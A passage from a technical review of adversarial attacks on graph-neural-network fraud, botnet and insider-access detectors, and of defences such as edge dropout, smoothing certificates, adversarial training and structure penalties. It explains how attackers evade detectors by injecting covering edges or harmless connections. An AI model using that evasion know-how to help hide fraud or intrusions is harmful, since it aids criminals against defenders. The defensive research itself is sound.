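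Adding fifty connections to a test set of about 60,000 raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 16%, or from about 28 to 220 false alarms among the 1,375 harmless connections. The detector's error rose steeply with the first few added connections and levelled off after about ten. The detector caught malicious traffic about as well as before, so a security team that tested it only on known attacks wouldn't notice the problem.

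These results are preliminary. Mouzaoui and colleagues say they come from a version of the attack that doesn't check whether the new connections follow network protocols. The attack also needs access to the graph and to the error function used in training, which an intruder is unlikely to have. About 98% of the test traffic was malicious, whereas traffic on a normal network is mostly benign, so a false-positive rate of 2% there would produce more false alarms than analysts could handle, even before an attack.

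Venturi and colleagues point out that sending malicious traffic to uninvolved machines could also cause false alarms, but they measured only how much malicious traffic the detectors caught. An attack success rate based on evasion doesn't measure false alarms. An attacker trying to cause them wants the detector to flag everything, and the success rate would then be zero because no malicious traffic would escape detection.

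### Which detectors held up, and at what cost?

GraphSAGE's good result on Ethereum doesn't carry over to other data. Frankart and colleagues suggest that sampling neighbours makes decisions more stable than attention does. But when Choi and colleagues attacked GraphSAGE using a stand-in model of the same type to design the attack, its miss rate rose from 26% to 97% on news articles and from 14% to 61% on insurance claims. Both of the traffic detectors that failed when attackers added connections were also versions of GraphSAGE.

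The evidence against attention is more consistent. In the same tests, MonTi raised an attention network's miss rate from 11% to 94% on news, from 35% to 93% on reviews and from 17% to 100% on insurance claims.

A low success rate can also mean that the attacker's search went badly. On reviews, CARE-GNN missed 56% of the frauds when the attacker used a plain GCN as the stand-in, but only 32% when the stand-in was another CARE-GNN. Knowing the type of detector should help an attacker, so the lower figure reflects the difficulty of optimising against CARE-GNN more than it reflects CARE-GNN's safety.

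The best-informed attackers did not always do the most damage. The botnet operator did more than the launderer, who knew the detector's weights, the whole graph and every label, despite knowing only some addresses and what harmless traffic looks like. The botnet operator's advantage was the freedom to add harmless neighbours. The hospital employee who hid an access with covering edges had the same freedom, but needed the detector's weights to use it effectively.

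The number of edges or nodes an attack changes is a poor measure of how hard it is to carry out. Sending a packet costs almost nothing and an Ethereum transaction costs a small fee, but a believable fake insurance claim may require a doctor willing to provide a false diagnosis, so it could be harder to arrange than a thousand connections.

The experiments also leave out the defender's reaction. They use recorded or simulated data, and the detector scores the graph only after all the attacker's changes are in place. A real gang would add its accounts over days or weeks, and an investigator who closed one of them halfway through could leave the rest more exposed.

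## Does dropping edges protect a detector?

Dropping edges at random during training does little to stop an attack. If the detector also scores many copies of the graph, each with edges dropped at random, and takes a vote, an attacker can't overturn a clear result by adding only one or two edges. For the same reason, though, the detector may miss a fraudster when the only evidence is one or two genuine edges.

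### Edge dropout during training

The standard method is DropEdge, which Rong, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed for GCNs with many layers. At the start of each epoch (one round of training), it randomly deletes a share of the edges, recalculates the weights of the remaining neighbours, and trains the model on the thinned graph. The next epoch starts from the full graph and deletes a different random set. Validation and testing use every edge.

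Rong and colleagues designed DropEdge to reduce over-fitting and over-smoothing, not to resist attacks. An over-fitted model memorises its training graph and does badly on new data. Over-smoothing happens when many rounds of averaging make all the embeddings alike. On the Cora citation network, DropEdge raised the accuracy of an eight-layer GCN from 78.7% to 85.8%, but that of a two-layer GCN only from 86.1% to 86.5%. The hospital detector has two layers, so DropEdge would probably improve its accuracy only slightly, even without an attacker.

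Dropping edges might still make a model more robust, since a model that sees a different graph in every epoch can't rely heavily on any single edge. But an attacker who adds several edges doesn't need the model to rely heavily on any one of them.

### Random dropping keeps the attacker's share

Suppose a node has $d$ genuine neighbours and $k$ injected ones, and each edge survives with the same probability. If $m$ edges survive, every set of $m$ edges is equally likely, so

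$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{injected neighbours kept}}{\text{all neighbours kept}}\right] = \frac{k}{d+k}$$

which is the injected share before any dropping. Rong and colleagues make a similar point in favour of DropEdge: because it leaves the expected neighbour average unchanged, it doesn't bias training. For the same reason, it doesn't filter out an attack.

The account in the averaging example has a value of 0.9, three neighbours at 0.8 and four injected neighbours at 0.1. Injected edges make up four sevenths of its links, and dropping edges at random leaves that share unchanged on average. If a detector drops edges only during training, it uses the full graph for scoring. The account then averages 0.46, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector misses it.

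If the detector dropped half of the edges at scoring time too, the account's score would average about 0.52 over many random copies of the graph, just enough to flag it. The increase comes entirely from the account's own value, which counts for more when the account has fewer neighbours. If a fraudster's own features looked ordinary, dropping edges would not help the analyst catch them.

### A vote over thinned graphs

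Dropping edges at scoring time works better if the detector takes a majority vote. The detector makes many copies of the graph, deletes each edge in each copy with probability $\beta$, and scores the target in every copy. It flags the target if more than half of the scores are anomalous. This is a form of randomised smoothing, a general method for making predictions that provably don't change when the input changes slightly.

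The guarantee is easy to derive for a fixed model. Let $q$ be the probability that a thinned copy of the clean graph leads to a flag, and suppose the attacker adds $K$ edges. All $K$ disappear from a copy with probability $\beta^K$. What remains is then a thinned copy of the clean graph, so the detector flags the target with probability $q$, as before. In the worst case, it never flags the target in the other copies. After the attack, therefore,

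$$P(\text{flag}) \ge \beta^K q$$

The table gives this lower bound for a target that the detector flags in 90% of clean copies:

| Added edges | 80% of edges deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

With 80% of edges deleted, the guarantee covers two added edges. The bound does not rule out hiding the target with three, though three might not be enough in practice.

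Ten covering accesses hid nearly half of the detected targets at the hospital. Guaranteeing a majority among the copies against ten such accesses would require deleting about 95% of edges, and a staff member who opened 16 records would then have no edges left in 44% of the copies. With so few edges, the detector is unlikely to flag the right people 90% of the time.

The analyst could instead flag a target when as few as 30% of the copies do. With 80% deletion, that would extend the guarantee from two added edges to four, but it would also cause more false alarms.

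The bound also requires that the attacker change only edges and that the model and threshold stay fixed, so it doesn't cover poisoning. With a two-layer model, $K$ must also include edges added to the target's neighbours.

### What published certificates cost

This bound is the simplest case of a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) proved a more general version in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, which works with any GNN and covers both added and removed edges. They estimated the vote from a million random copies and allowed for sampling error, so each certificate holds with 99% confidence. They also trained the model on randomly altered graphs, much as DropEdge does, so that it could score the random copies accurately.

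In their tests on citation networks, added edges were the hardest change to certify against, and they concluded that none of the three GNNs they tried was really robust. Deleting edges at random protects much better against an attacker who removes edges. In that case, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{flag}) \ge 1 - \frac{1-q}{\beta^K}$$

With 80% deletion and a clean value of 0.9, a majority survives the removal of any seven edges.

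A guarantee against edge removal is useful because the graph an analyst receives may already contain injected edges. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the unknown clean graph is then the observed one with some edges removed. If the detector labels an account normal in 90% of the copies, removing up to seven edges can't reverse the majority, so an attack that injected seven or fewer edges can't be the reason the account passed. Accounts that pass by a narrow margin are worth checking again.

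The detector can get stronger guarantees against added edges by also adding random edges to each copy, so that the attacker's edges make less difference. But real graphs are so sparse that the random edges soon outnumber the real ones. On a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, adding 1% of the missing edges would give each paper about 28 random links, compared with an average of six real ones.

*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage on the Citeseer citation network. Adding 20% of the missing edges and deleting 60% of the real ones reduced accuracy to 14.7%, no better than guessing among the six subjects. To counter this, the method removes links between papers with dissimilar features and adds links between similar ones before each vote, then discards votes in which the model has low confidence. With these changes, the model classified 72.6% of papers correctly with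 a guarantee against any 20 added edges.

The guarantee may come largely from ignoring the original graph, even though the method appears to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. At that noise level, a typical paper keeps one or two of its real links and gains about 420 random ones, and the repair step then chooses among them by features alone. Certified accuracy was the same for 20 added edges as for none, which suggests that the real links hardly affected the predictions. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair step helps less when features are missing or uninformative. It would therefore help less in a fraud detector that needs links because fraudsters have ordinary-looking features.

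Another type of certificate avoids random sampling by sorting edges into fixed groups based on the identities of their two nodes. The model's prediction from each group counts as one vote. An added edge falls in only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 80 of 100 groups flag a target, at least 51 will still flag it after 29 additions. *AGNNCert* (2025) extended this approach to attackers who also change features or nodes.

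When Lai and colleagues ran it with 100 groups on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, accuracy was 84.2%, and 83.0% of predictions were both correct and certified against 30 changes. Each group held only about half a link per product, so these results probably also came mostly from product features.

Fake accounts complicate the edge count because one account can add many edges. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) developed certificates for attackers who inject nodes. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) points out that deleting edges can cut an injected node off from the target, but how often this happens depends on how the two are connected. If a fake account's only link is to the target, deleting that link cuts it off, but an account that also links to the target's neighbours can still reach the target through them.

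These accuracy figures all come from sorting papers or products into categories, not from anomaly detection. For fraud, certified accuracy would be misleading, because even a detector that never flags anything would score highly. A bank would need to know what share of fraudsters the detector is guaranteed to catch at an acceptable false-positive rate. Even for ordinary classification, Bahi describes certificates as limited to restricted attacks and modest budgets.

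### Learning which edges to drop

Random dropping treats a link between two old business partners the same as one a fraudster made yesterday. ADEdgeDrop, a method by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ADEdgeDrop*, trains a second GNN to decide which edges the main one should see. Like LineGraphSAGE, this edge predictor treats each edge as a node. It learns to keep edges whose two ends have similar features, as measured by

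$$\text{sim}_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the features of the two nodes and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The "adversarial" part of the name refers to how the predictor trains. At each step, the method searches for the small disturbance to the predictor's output that increases its error most, and then trains the predictor to do well despite it. No attacker is involved.

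Chen and colleagues compared it with six other methods, including DropEdge, on eight networks. With a GCN, it was between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points more accurate than DropEdge. They also trained an ordinary GCN on the edges that the predictor had kept, and another after removing the same number at random. Four of the eight results were:

| Network | Edges removed | Accuracy, all edges | Random removal | Learned removal |
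|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical papers) | 57% | 77.1% | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| ACM (computing papers) | 70% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| Chameleon (Wikipedia pages) | 50% | 48.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| Actor (film actors) | 22% | 20.8% | 21.2% | 23.7% |

Learned removal beat random removal on all eight networks and beat the full graph on three, so the choice of edges clearly matters.

The evidence on attacks is much weaker. The "attacks" added or removed 5–40% of edges at random, not edges chosen to fool the model, and the task was again ordinary node classification. ADEdgeDrop usually lost less accuracy than the other methods, and added edges did more harm than removed ones. In the main accuracy tests, ADEdgeDrop also used the complete graph for scoring, as DropEdge does. Used that way, it would not remove a covering edge that appeared after training.

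The similarity rule may not suit anomaly detection. It would tend to remove a fraudster's links to honest accounts that look different, which is useful. But it would keep an injected link to an account with similar features, and an attacker who creates fake accounts can choose their features. It would also tend to drop the link between a paediatric nurse and an elderly woman's record, which a hospital wants to find.

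### A test on fraud and abuse data

The most relevant experiment is in *Beyond Homophily* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an anomaly detector called SparseGAD. It learns a value between −1 and 1 for every pair of nodes. A value near 1 means the nodes are alike, near −1 that they are unlike, and near 0 that the link is worthless. SparseGAD removes links whose value is within 0.05 of zero and connects each node to a few new neighbours that seem informative. Unlike ADEdgeDrop, it uses the altered graph for scoring too.

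Links between unlike nodes stay in the graph with a negative weight, so a node can be contrasted with its unlike neighbours. This matters because anomalies in the three test datasets had few links to one another. On average, other anomalies made up 20% of an anomaly's neighbours among Yelp reviews, 10% among Amazon reviewers and almost none among Reddit users.

The table shows average precision on unaltered graphs. One variant of SparseGAD leaves the edges as they are, and the other has no negative weights. BWGNN, a rival detector, uses filters to preserve sharp differences between neighbours.

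| Data (share of nodes used in training) | SparseGAD | Edges left as they are | No negative weights | BWGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (1%) | 40.8% | 38.5% | 35.1% | 36.2% |
| Yelp (40%) | 65.8% | 63.8% | 51.5% | 62.9% |
| Amazon (1%) | 81.4% | 80.3% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| Amazon (40%) | 89.2% | 89.7% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Reddit (40%) | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.7% |

Changing the edges improved average precision by at most about two points and slightly reduced it in one case. The negative weights added up to 14 points. Most of SparseGAD's advantage therefore came from treating unlike neighbours differently rather than from dropping edges.

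Gong and colleagues then poisoned the Yelp and Amazon graphs before training. One attack added random edges, at most doubling the number in the graph. The other, DICE, targeted the anomalies in the test set by removing links between nodes with the same label and adding links between nodes with different labels. SparseGAD had a higher AUC than five other detectors in most of these tests. With DICE at a 20% rate on Yelp, most of the added links received values near zero, so SparseGAD would have removed them.

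These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that dropping edges produced them. The comparison under attack left out the version of SparseGAD that keeps all the edges, so the negative weights may explain the results instead. DICE also picks links by label, ignoring the values SparseGAD will give them. An adaptive attacker would look for links that the detector values highly and that still make the target look normal. In other ways DICE is unrealistically strong, since it needs the labels and deletes links that most users couldn't delete. The tests also report only AUC, not how many anomalies escaped detection.

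### What if the dropped edge was the evidence?

The guarantee from voting also applies to genuine edges, because the calculation doesn't depend on who added an edge. A detector that no two added edges can mislead will therefore also miss fraud that only two new edges reveal. Suppose an account gets a normal verdict in 90% of copies, and then pays two accounts known to be fraudulent. With 80% deletion, at least 58% of the copies still give a normal verdict, so the detector doesn't flag the account, however incriminating the payments are.

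Dropping edges does more damage to patterns made of several edges. If money moves in a circle through five accounts, all five payments survive 80% deletion in only about one copy in 3,000. In a fraud ring where an account's 20 neighbours have all paid one another, the account's egonet has 210 edges, far more than the 49 that OddBall's line predicted in the star example. After 80% deletion, the egonet has on average four neighbours and between five and six edges. The same line predicts about six, so the ring looks ordinary unless the analyst refits the line to thinned graphs.

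Dropping edges only in training is less drastic, because the detector still scores the full pattern, though it may not have learned to recognise it. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) found that DropEdge and similar methods help when the answer depends on nearby nodes and do harm when it depends on distant ones. Dropping edges leaves fewer routes through the graph, so less information from distant nodes reaches the target. Those experiments used ordinary node classification, but tracing money through a chain of accounts also requires information from distant nodes.

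Running the voting detector alongside an ordinary one, and investigating anything that either flags, could limit the loss. The ordinary detector could still react to a single revealing payment, while the vote would catch some accounts that had used one or two added edges to hide. However, investigators would have to deal with false alarms from both detectors, and the combination would be no better than the ordinary detector alone against fraudsters whom only one or two edges give away.

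## Does training on adversarial examples protect a detector?

Adversarial training can protect a detector, though mainly against attacks like those used in training. In the best result, a botnet detector missed nearly all the traffic the Menti botnet sent once the attacker added harmless connections. After adversarial training, it caught more than 90% of malicious connections.

Researchers use "adversarial" in two senses. In adversarial training, the defender alters data to fool the detector, then trains the detector on that data. Adversarial negatives are artificial anomalies that lie close to normal data. They help the detector learn a tighter boundary around normal behaviour, but they don't imitate an attack.

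### Attacking the detector while it trains

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. Heijmans and colleagues write it for payment graphs in essentially this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)} L\big(f_\theta(G'), \mathbf{y}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $\mathbf{y}$ holds the correct labels, and $\mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)$ contains every graph that differs from the real graph $G$ by at most $\Delta$ changes. Training alternates between an inner and an outer step:

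$$G'_t \approx \arg\max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G,\Delta)} L\big(f_{\theta_t}(G'), \mathbf{y}\big), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_t}(G'_t), \mathbf{y}\big)$$

The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the altered graph that causes the largest error. The outer step keeps that graph fixed and moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the error. The next inner step repeats the search with the new weights.

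Training on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker acts after the detector is trained. This is true of evasion, but in poisoning the attacker alters the data before training. A detector that has learned to withstand covering edges, which attackers add to hide anomalies, may therefore still be easy to poison.

In the earlier example of the averaging classifier, four added honest neighbours brought a fraudulent account's average down from 0.825 to 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5. If training includes the altered account, still labelled as fraud, the outer step has to lower the threshold below 0.46. With a threshold of 0.33, the attacker would need nine added edges instead of four. But that threshold would also wrongly flag an honest account at 0.1 that has dealt with one fraudster at 0.9 and one honest account at 0.1, because its average is 0.37.

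Besides adjusting its threshold, a real GNN can give more weight to a node's own features, which added edges can't change. If training pushed this too far, the detector would be robust only because it had nearly stopped using the graph.

Heijmans and colleagues found that adversarial training consistently made their money-laundering detectors more robust to redirected payments. On the artificial payment graphs, redirecting a tenth of all payments cut average precision from 99% to 80%. With adversarial training, the detector reached about 88% under the same attack, recovering less than half of the loss.

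Most other methods change the node features, the weights or the graph structure during training, according to *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes changing the embeddings. A model that has learned to tolerate small changes in features or embeddings won't necessarily tolerate an attacker adding ten edges.

### Why random negatives are too easy

Link predictors train on pairs of nodes that never connected, and developers often pick these pairs at random.

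Suppose a hospital has 20 departments of equal size, and staff open records only in their own department. About 95% of random staff–record pairs cross departments. A model that checks only whether the departments match would rank a real access above a random pair 97.5% of the time, counting ties as half, so its AUC would be 0.975. But if a nurse looks up a neighbour who is a patient in her own department, the model can't distinguish this access from her real work, and its AUC on such cases is 0.5.

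If half of the negatives came from the nurse's own department, the department rule would reach an AUC of only 0.75. The detector would then have to learn other signals, such as the ward or the time of day.

The model also comes to learn little from easy negatives. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient on a negative's logit equals the probability the model gives that pair. A cross-department pair at 0.01 therefore produces a fiftieth of the gradient that a same-department pair at 0.5 does.

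Hard negatives can also increase false alarms. Some of the records the nurse has not yet opened belong to next week's patients, and a model that learned to treat those nurse-record pairs as abnormal would flag the nurse for opening them.

### AEGIS and GGAD

Two detectors of anomalous nodes generate their own negative training examples. *Inductive Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced AEGIS, which first trains an autoencoder whose embeddings reflect how nodes differ from their neighbours. It then trains a generator, which produces potential anomalies, against a discriminator, which learns to separate them from normal data. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to draw a closer boundary around the normal data.

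AEGIS trains its detector against a generator that never alters the graph's edges. Ding and colleagues designed it to find anomalies among nodes that join after training, without retraining the model. *Graph Learning for Anomaly Analytics* (Ren, Xia and colleagues, 2022) lists AEGIS's test data as BlogCatalog, Flickr and the ACM citation network.

GGAD, from Qiao, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Semi-supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, starts from a set of nodes known to be normal. They criticise AEGIS for adding random noise to embeddings without considering how the artificial anomalies would be linked to other nodes. GGAD builds each artificial anomaly from the embeddings of a normal node's neighbours, then adjusts it using two losses:

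$$\ell_{\text{affinity}} = \max\{0,\; \alpha - (\tau_{\text{normal}} - \tau_{\text{artificial}})\}, \qquad \ell_{\text{closeness}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i - (\mathbf{h}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon})\rVert^2$$

In the affinity loss, $\tau$ is the average similarity between nodes and their neighbours. The loss is zero only if the artificial anomalies resemble their neighbours less than normal nodes do, by at least $\alpha$ (0.7 in the experiments). The closeness loss, averaged over the $n$ artificial anomalies, pulls each one, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i$, towards the embedding $\mathbf{h}_i$ of the normal node whose neighbours it shares, with a little noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ to keep the two apart. A classifier then learns to separate the artificial anomalies from the normal nodes.

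The table shows the average precision of the same kind of classifier trained on different negatives. Amazon links reviewers, T-Finance links accounts by transactions, and Elliptic records Bitcoin payments.

| Negatives | Amazon | T-Finance | Elliptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal nodes relabelled as anomalies | 17.6% | 4.0% | 19.8% |
| Pure random noise | 53.8% | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| Normal embeddings plus a little noise | 4.0% | 6.8% | 16.8% |
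| GGAD | 78.4% | 19.2% | 24.3% |

Being close to normal data isn't enough to make a negative example useful. On Amazon, using normal embeddings with a little added noise as negatives gave an AUC of 0.23, so the classifier usually ranked real anomalies as less suspicious than normal nodes. On T-Finance, pure noise did almost as well as GGAD.

Neither detector appears to have been tested against an attacker who changes the graph. In GGAD's robustness test, up to 20% of the training nodes labelled as normal were anomalies. Every detector got worse as that share rose, but GGAD stayed ahead of the others. This result is useful to a bank whose investigators have missed some fraudsters, but the test did not alter any edges.

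An attack could undermine the assumption behind the affinity loss. Suppose a fraudster has a similarity of 0.2 to each of three neighbours, then adds links to four accounts with a similarity of 0.9. The fraudster's average similarity rises to 0.6, which no longer looks much like that of the artificial anomalies.

### Early experiments with autoencoders

In *On Generalization of Graph Autoencoders with Adversarial Training*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2021) used a min-max method to train an anomaly detector with the same design as DOMINANT. The inner step changed the inputs in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error, and the outer step penalised the model if this changed its embeddings.

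They tested two ways of limiting the changes. One limits their overall size, and the other limits each change separately. The table shows AUC on graphs with artificial anomalies, made by linking nodes into cliques of 15 and by swapping features:

| Training | Flickr | BlogCatalog | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.2% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| Adversarial, overall limit | 84.9% | 84.7% | 74.2% |
| Adversarial, separate limits | 81.1% | 82.8% | 75.3% |

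Adversarial training improved accuracy in five of the six comparisons, by up to 4.7 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that embeddings trained this way are less affected by the anomalies in the graph. But they tested only on unaltered graphs, so the results don't show whether adversarial training makes a detector more resistant to attack.

The inner step couldn't have simulated a covering edge anyway, because it computed the altered matrix as $\mathbf{A}' = \mathbf{A} \odot \mathbf{M}'$, multiplying each entry of the adjacency matrix by an adjustable weight. A missing edge has an entry of 0, which stays 0 whatever the weight.

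### A two-step defence against poisoning

*Improving Robustness of GNN-based Anomaly Detection by Graph Adversarial Training* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses poisoning directly. In the first step of its method, a generator changes features and edges within a budget. The generator is trained to make the model misclassify nodes, and also to make it mispredict edges, because a detector can often recognise a disguised fraudster by their connections.

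In the second step, a contrastive loss pulls each node towards its own egonet in the original graph and pushes it away from nodes in the altered one. The method uses a simulated attack to produce these adversarial negatives. Another term is meant to repair the graph's structure.

The table shows AUC before and after the generator's attack. The defence uses GIN as its GNN. GeniePath was the strongest of the seven undefended detectors under this attack on all four datasets.

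| Data | GIN, clean | GIN, attacked | GeniePath, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Reddit users | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Bitcoin Alpha traders | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Amazon reviewers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The defence raised GIN's AUC under attack by 0.04 to 0.09 and did not reduce it on clean data. The defended detector beat GeniePath by less, 0.02 to 0.05. The defence also weakened quickly as the attacker's budget grew. On Bitcoin Alpha, tripling the budget reduced the defended detector's AUC from 0.72 to 0.59, compared with 0.57 for GeniePath.

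Apart from random changes, these tests used only one attack, which came from the same kind of generator that the defence trains with. A different poisoning method might do more damage. The defence also treats the graph it receives as clean. If a real attacker has already poisoned that graph, the contrastive loss will pull nodes towards egonets that contain the false edges.

### Hardening a botnet detector

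Galli and colleagues trained E-GraphSAGE without the inner search. They used ordinary traffic for the first 100 epochs, then added altered copies of harmless connections for another 100. Each copy kept the original's duration, byte count and other features, but ran between two endpoints that had very few connections. Galli and colleagues increased the number of copies every 20 epochs but kept it limited because large changes gave the defender no advantage and could reduce accuracy on clean traffic.

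This probably works because many malicious connections also come from endpoints with few links. When training adds harmless connections around these endpoints, the model can no longer classify a connection as harmless just because it has a harmless neighbour.

They tested the detector against the three attacks that Venturi and colleagues had used:

- **Harmless connections from compromised endpoints (1 to 20 added).** This attack did the most damage in nearly all tests. For the Menti botnet, the original detector caught an average of 2.7% of malicious connections across the attack sizes, and the hardened one caught 92.6%. With 565 malicious connections in the test data, that is a rise from about 15 to about 523.
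- **Extra malicious connections (1 to 20 added).** The original detection rate often fell and then recovered, as in the earlier tests. Hardening slowed the fall.
- **New endpoints (1 to 1,000 added).** The original detector suffered only when the attacker added more than 100. The hardened version again did better.

Menti was the best case, and Galli and colleagues give the other detection rates only as curves. The gains were clearest for five of the 13 types of malicious traffic, and no hardened detector caught everything. Still, detectors trained with modest changes also improved against larger ones, and training with harmless connections helped against malicious ones.

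The loss on clean data was small on average. Across the five botnets, recall rose from 94.0% to 95.3% while precision fell from 98.0% to 97.4%. The trade-off was clearer for the Virut botnet, where precision fell from 97.9% to 94.7%. The detector caught about 200 more malicious connections but raised about 340 false alarms instead of 127. On a real network, where harmless traffic outnumbers malicious traffic by far more than ten to one, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra detections by much more.

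### Adversarial views in contrastive learning

Contrastive methods can also train against altered graphs. They make two versions of a graph and train a GNN to give each node similar embeddings in both. ARIEL and SP-AGCL use gradients to find a version in which the embeddings differ as much as possible, and then train the GNN to reduce the difference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Edge Self-Adversarial Augmentation Enhances Graph Contrastive Learning Against Neighborhood Inconsistency* that such methods neglect links between unlike nodes. Their method, EDA-GCL, computes a weight for each direction of every edge and uses these weights to place the edge in one of two views. An inner step makes the two views' neighbourhoods as different as possible, subject to a penalty on extreme weights, and an outer step trains the GNN to produce similar representations for both views.

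The difference matters most on heterophilic graphs, and fraud graphs are often heterophilic. On a graph of links between Wikipedia pages about chameleons, EDA-GCL classified 69.7% of pages correctly, compared with 57.0% for SP-AGCL and 49.3% for ARIEL. EDA-GCL was also more robust than both when Chen, Wei and colleagues attacked citation networks, whether before or after training.

All of these attacks targeted ordinary node classification, and the results may not carry over to anomaly detection. A contrastive detector such as CoLA flags nodes that don't fit their neighbourhood, so training that makes embeddings insensitive to the neighbourhood could weaken the signal it relies on.

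### What the inner search costs

A thorough inner search is slow because training repeats it at every step. On the PubMed citation network, generating the adversarial views took ARIEL 28 seconds per epoch and SP-AGCL 22 seconds. EDA-GCL took 0.55 seconds because it considers only the network's roughly 44,000 existing edges, not all of the roughly 194 million possible pairs. The drawback for a defender is that this search leaves out covering edges, which link pairs that weren't linked before.

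The payment attack that Heijmans and colleagues use for training could redirect any payment to any account. With a million accounts and ten million payments, it would have to adjust ten trillion values. They avoid this by working on a small random block of payments and possible recipients at a time, and replacing the least useful payments in the block as the search goes on. The running time of Zheng and colleagues' defence also grows with the number of nodes times the number of edges, and their largest graph had only about 79,000 edges.

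Searches that use less computation find weaker attacks. Huang and colleagues took a single gradient step and found that accuracy was slightly worse with more steps, but they were trying to improve performance on clean data. A defender who expects a determined attacker has more reason to run a longer search.

### Learning to accept real anomalies

Adversarial training assumes that the correct label stays the same when the graph changes. This is true for a known fraudster who adds honest contacts, but it is less safe to assume for an account that the detector classifies as normal. A detector trained to keep classifying an account as normal after two strange payments appear will do so even when the payments are real evidence of fraud. Voting over thinned graphs has the same weakness.

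Adversarial training is riskiest for unsupervised detectors. They usually treat the whole training graph as mostly normal, including any fraudsters in it, and have no confirmed frauds to counter that assumption. Making the model's output stable around every node then makes it stable around those fraudsters too.

The hardened botnet detector has a similar risk. Its altered copies are harmless connections between rarely used endpoints, so the model learns that such connections can be normal. An intruder moving quietly between computers may create very similar connections. Recall on the known botnets didn't fall, but those botnets also have distinctive traffic features, and an intruder using stolen passwords might not have them.

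### Attacks that training did not include

Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks that resemble the training examples, and that it can create a false sense of robustness. Their test attacker chose destinations at random and had no knowledge of the defence. GIANT, in which the attacker plans its connections, would be a harder test, and an attack adapted to the defence would be harder still.

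The changes allowed in the inner step also limit what the detector can learn. A money-laundering detector trained on redirected payments is not trained on launderers who make new payments to honest shops. Heijmans and colleagues keep the number of payments fixed, partly because that makes the search easier, so their training never produces such a case. The budget used in training is another limit. In the averaging example, training on four covering edges moved the threshold to 0.33, and an attacker who could add nine would still get through.

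## Can a penalty on graph structure limit the effect of injected edges?

A penalty can limit the effect of injected edges when they break a pattern that genuine edges follow. On a citation network where an attack had changed a quarter of the edges, such penalties raised a GNN's accuracy from 48% to 70%. They suit anomaly detection less well, because genuine anomalies often break the same pattern and an attacker can choose edges that follow it.

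Topology-aware regularisation adds terms to the training loss that depend on the graph's structure. Unlike adversarial training, it needs no simulated attack, but the defender has to decide in advance what a clean graph looks like.

### Penalising links between unlike nodes

The Laplacian smoothness penalty adds up the squared feature differences across all links:

$$\text{tr}(\mathbf{X}^T\mathbf{L}\mathbf{X}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbf{L} = \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{S}$$

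$S_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, the diagonal matrix $\mathbf{D}$ holds each node's total link weight, and $\mathbf{L}$ is the graph Laplacian. If two linked accounts have values of 0.9 and 0.1, their link adds (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 to the penalty. A link between accounts with values of 0.9 and 0.8 adds only 0.01.

Suppose the defender lets training adjust the weight $s$ of each link, which starts at 1, and also penalises the squared change in the adjacency matrix. For a single link, the loss and the best weight are

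$$2(1-s)^2 + \lambda s (x_i - x_j)^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = 1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

as long as the result is not negative. With $\lambda = 5$, the link between 0.9 and 0.1 falls to a weight of 0.2, while the one between 0.9 and 0.8 stays at 0.99. In the earlier averaging example, four injected neighbours at 0.1 pulled a fraudulent account's average down to 0.46. With these weights the average is 0.70, and the classifier flags the account again.

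### Low rank and sparsity

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, combined smoothness with two other penalties in a defence called Pro-GNN. They had examined graphs poisoned by metattack, which aims to lower a GNN's overall accuracy. The attack tended to link nodes with very different features, and it raised the rank of the adjacency matrix. Attackers also add edges more often than they delete them. Pro-GNN has a penalty for each of these tendencies:

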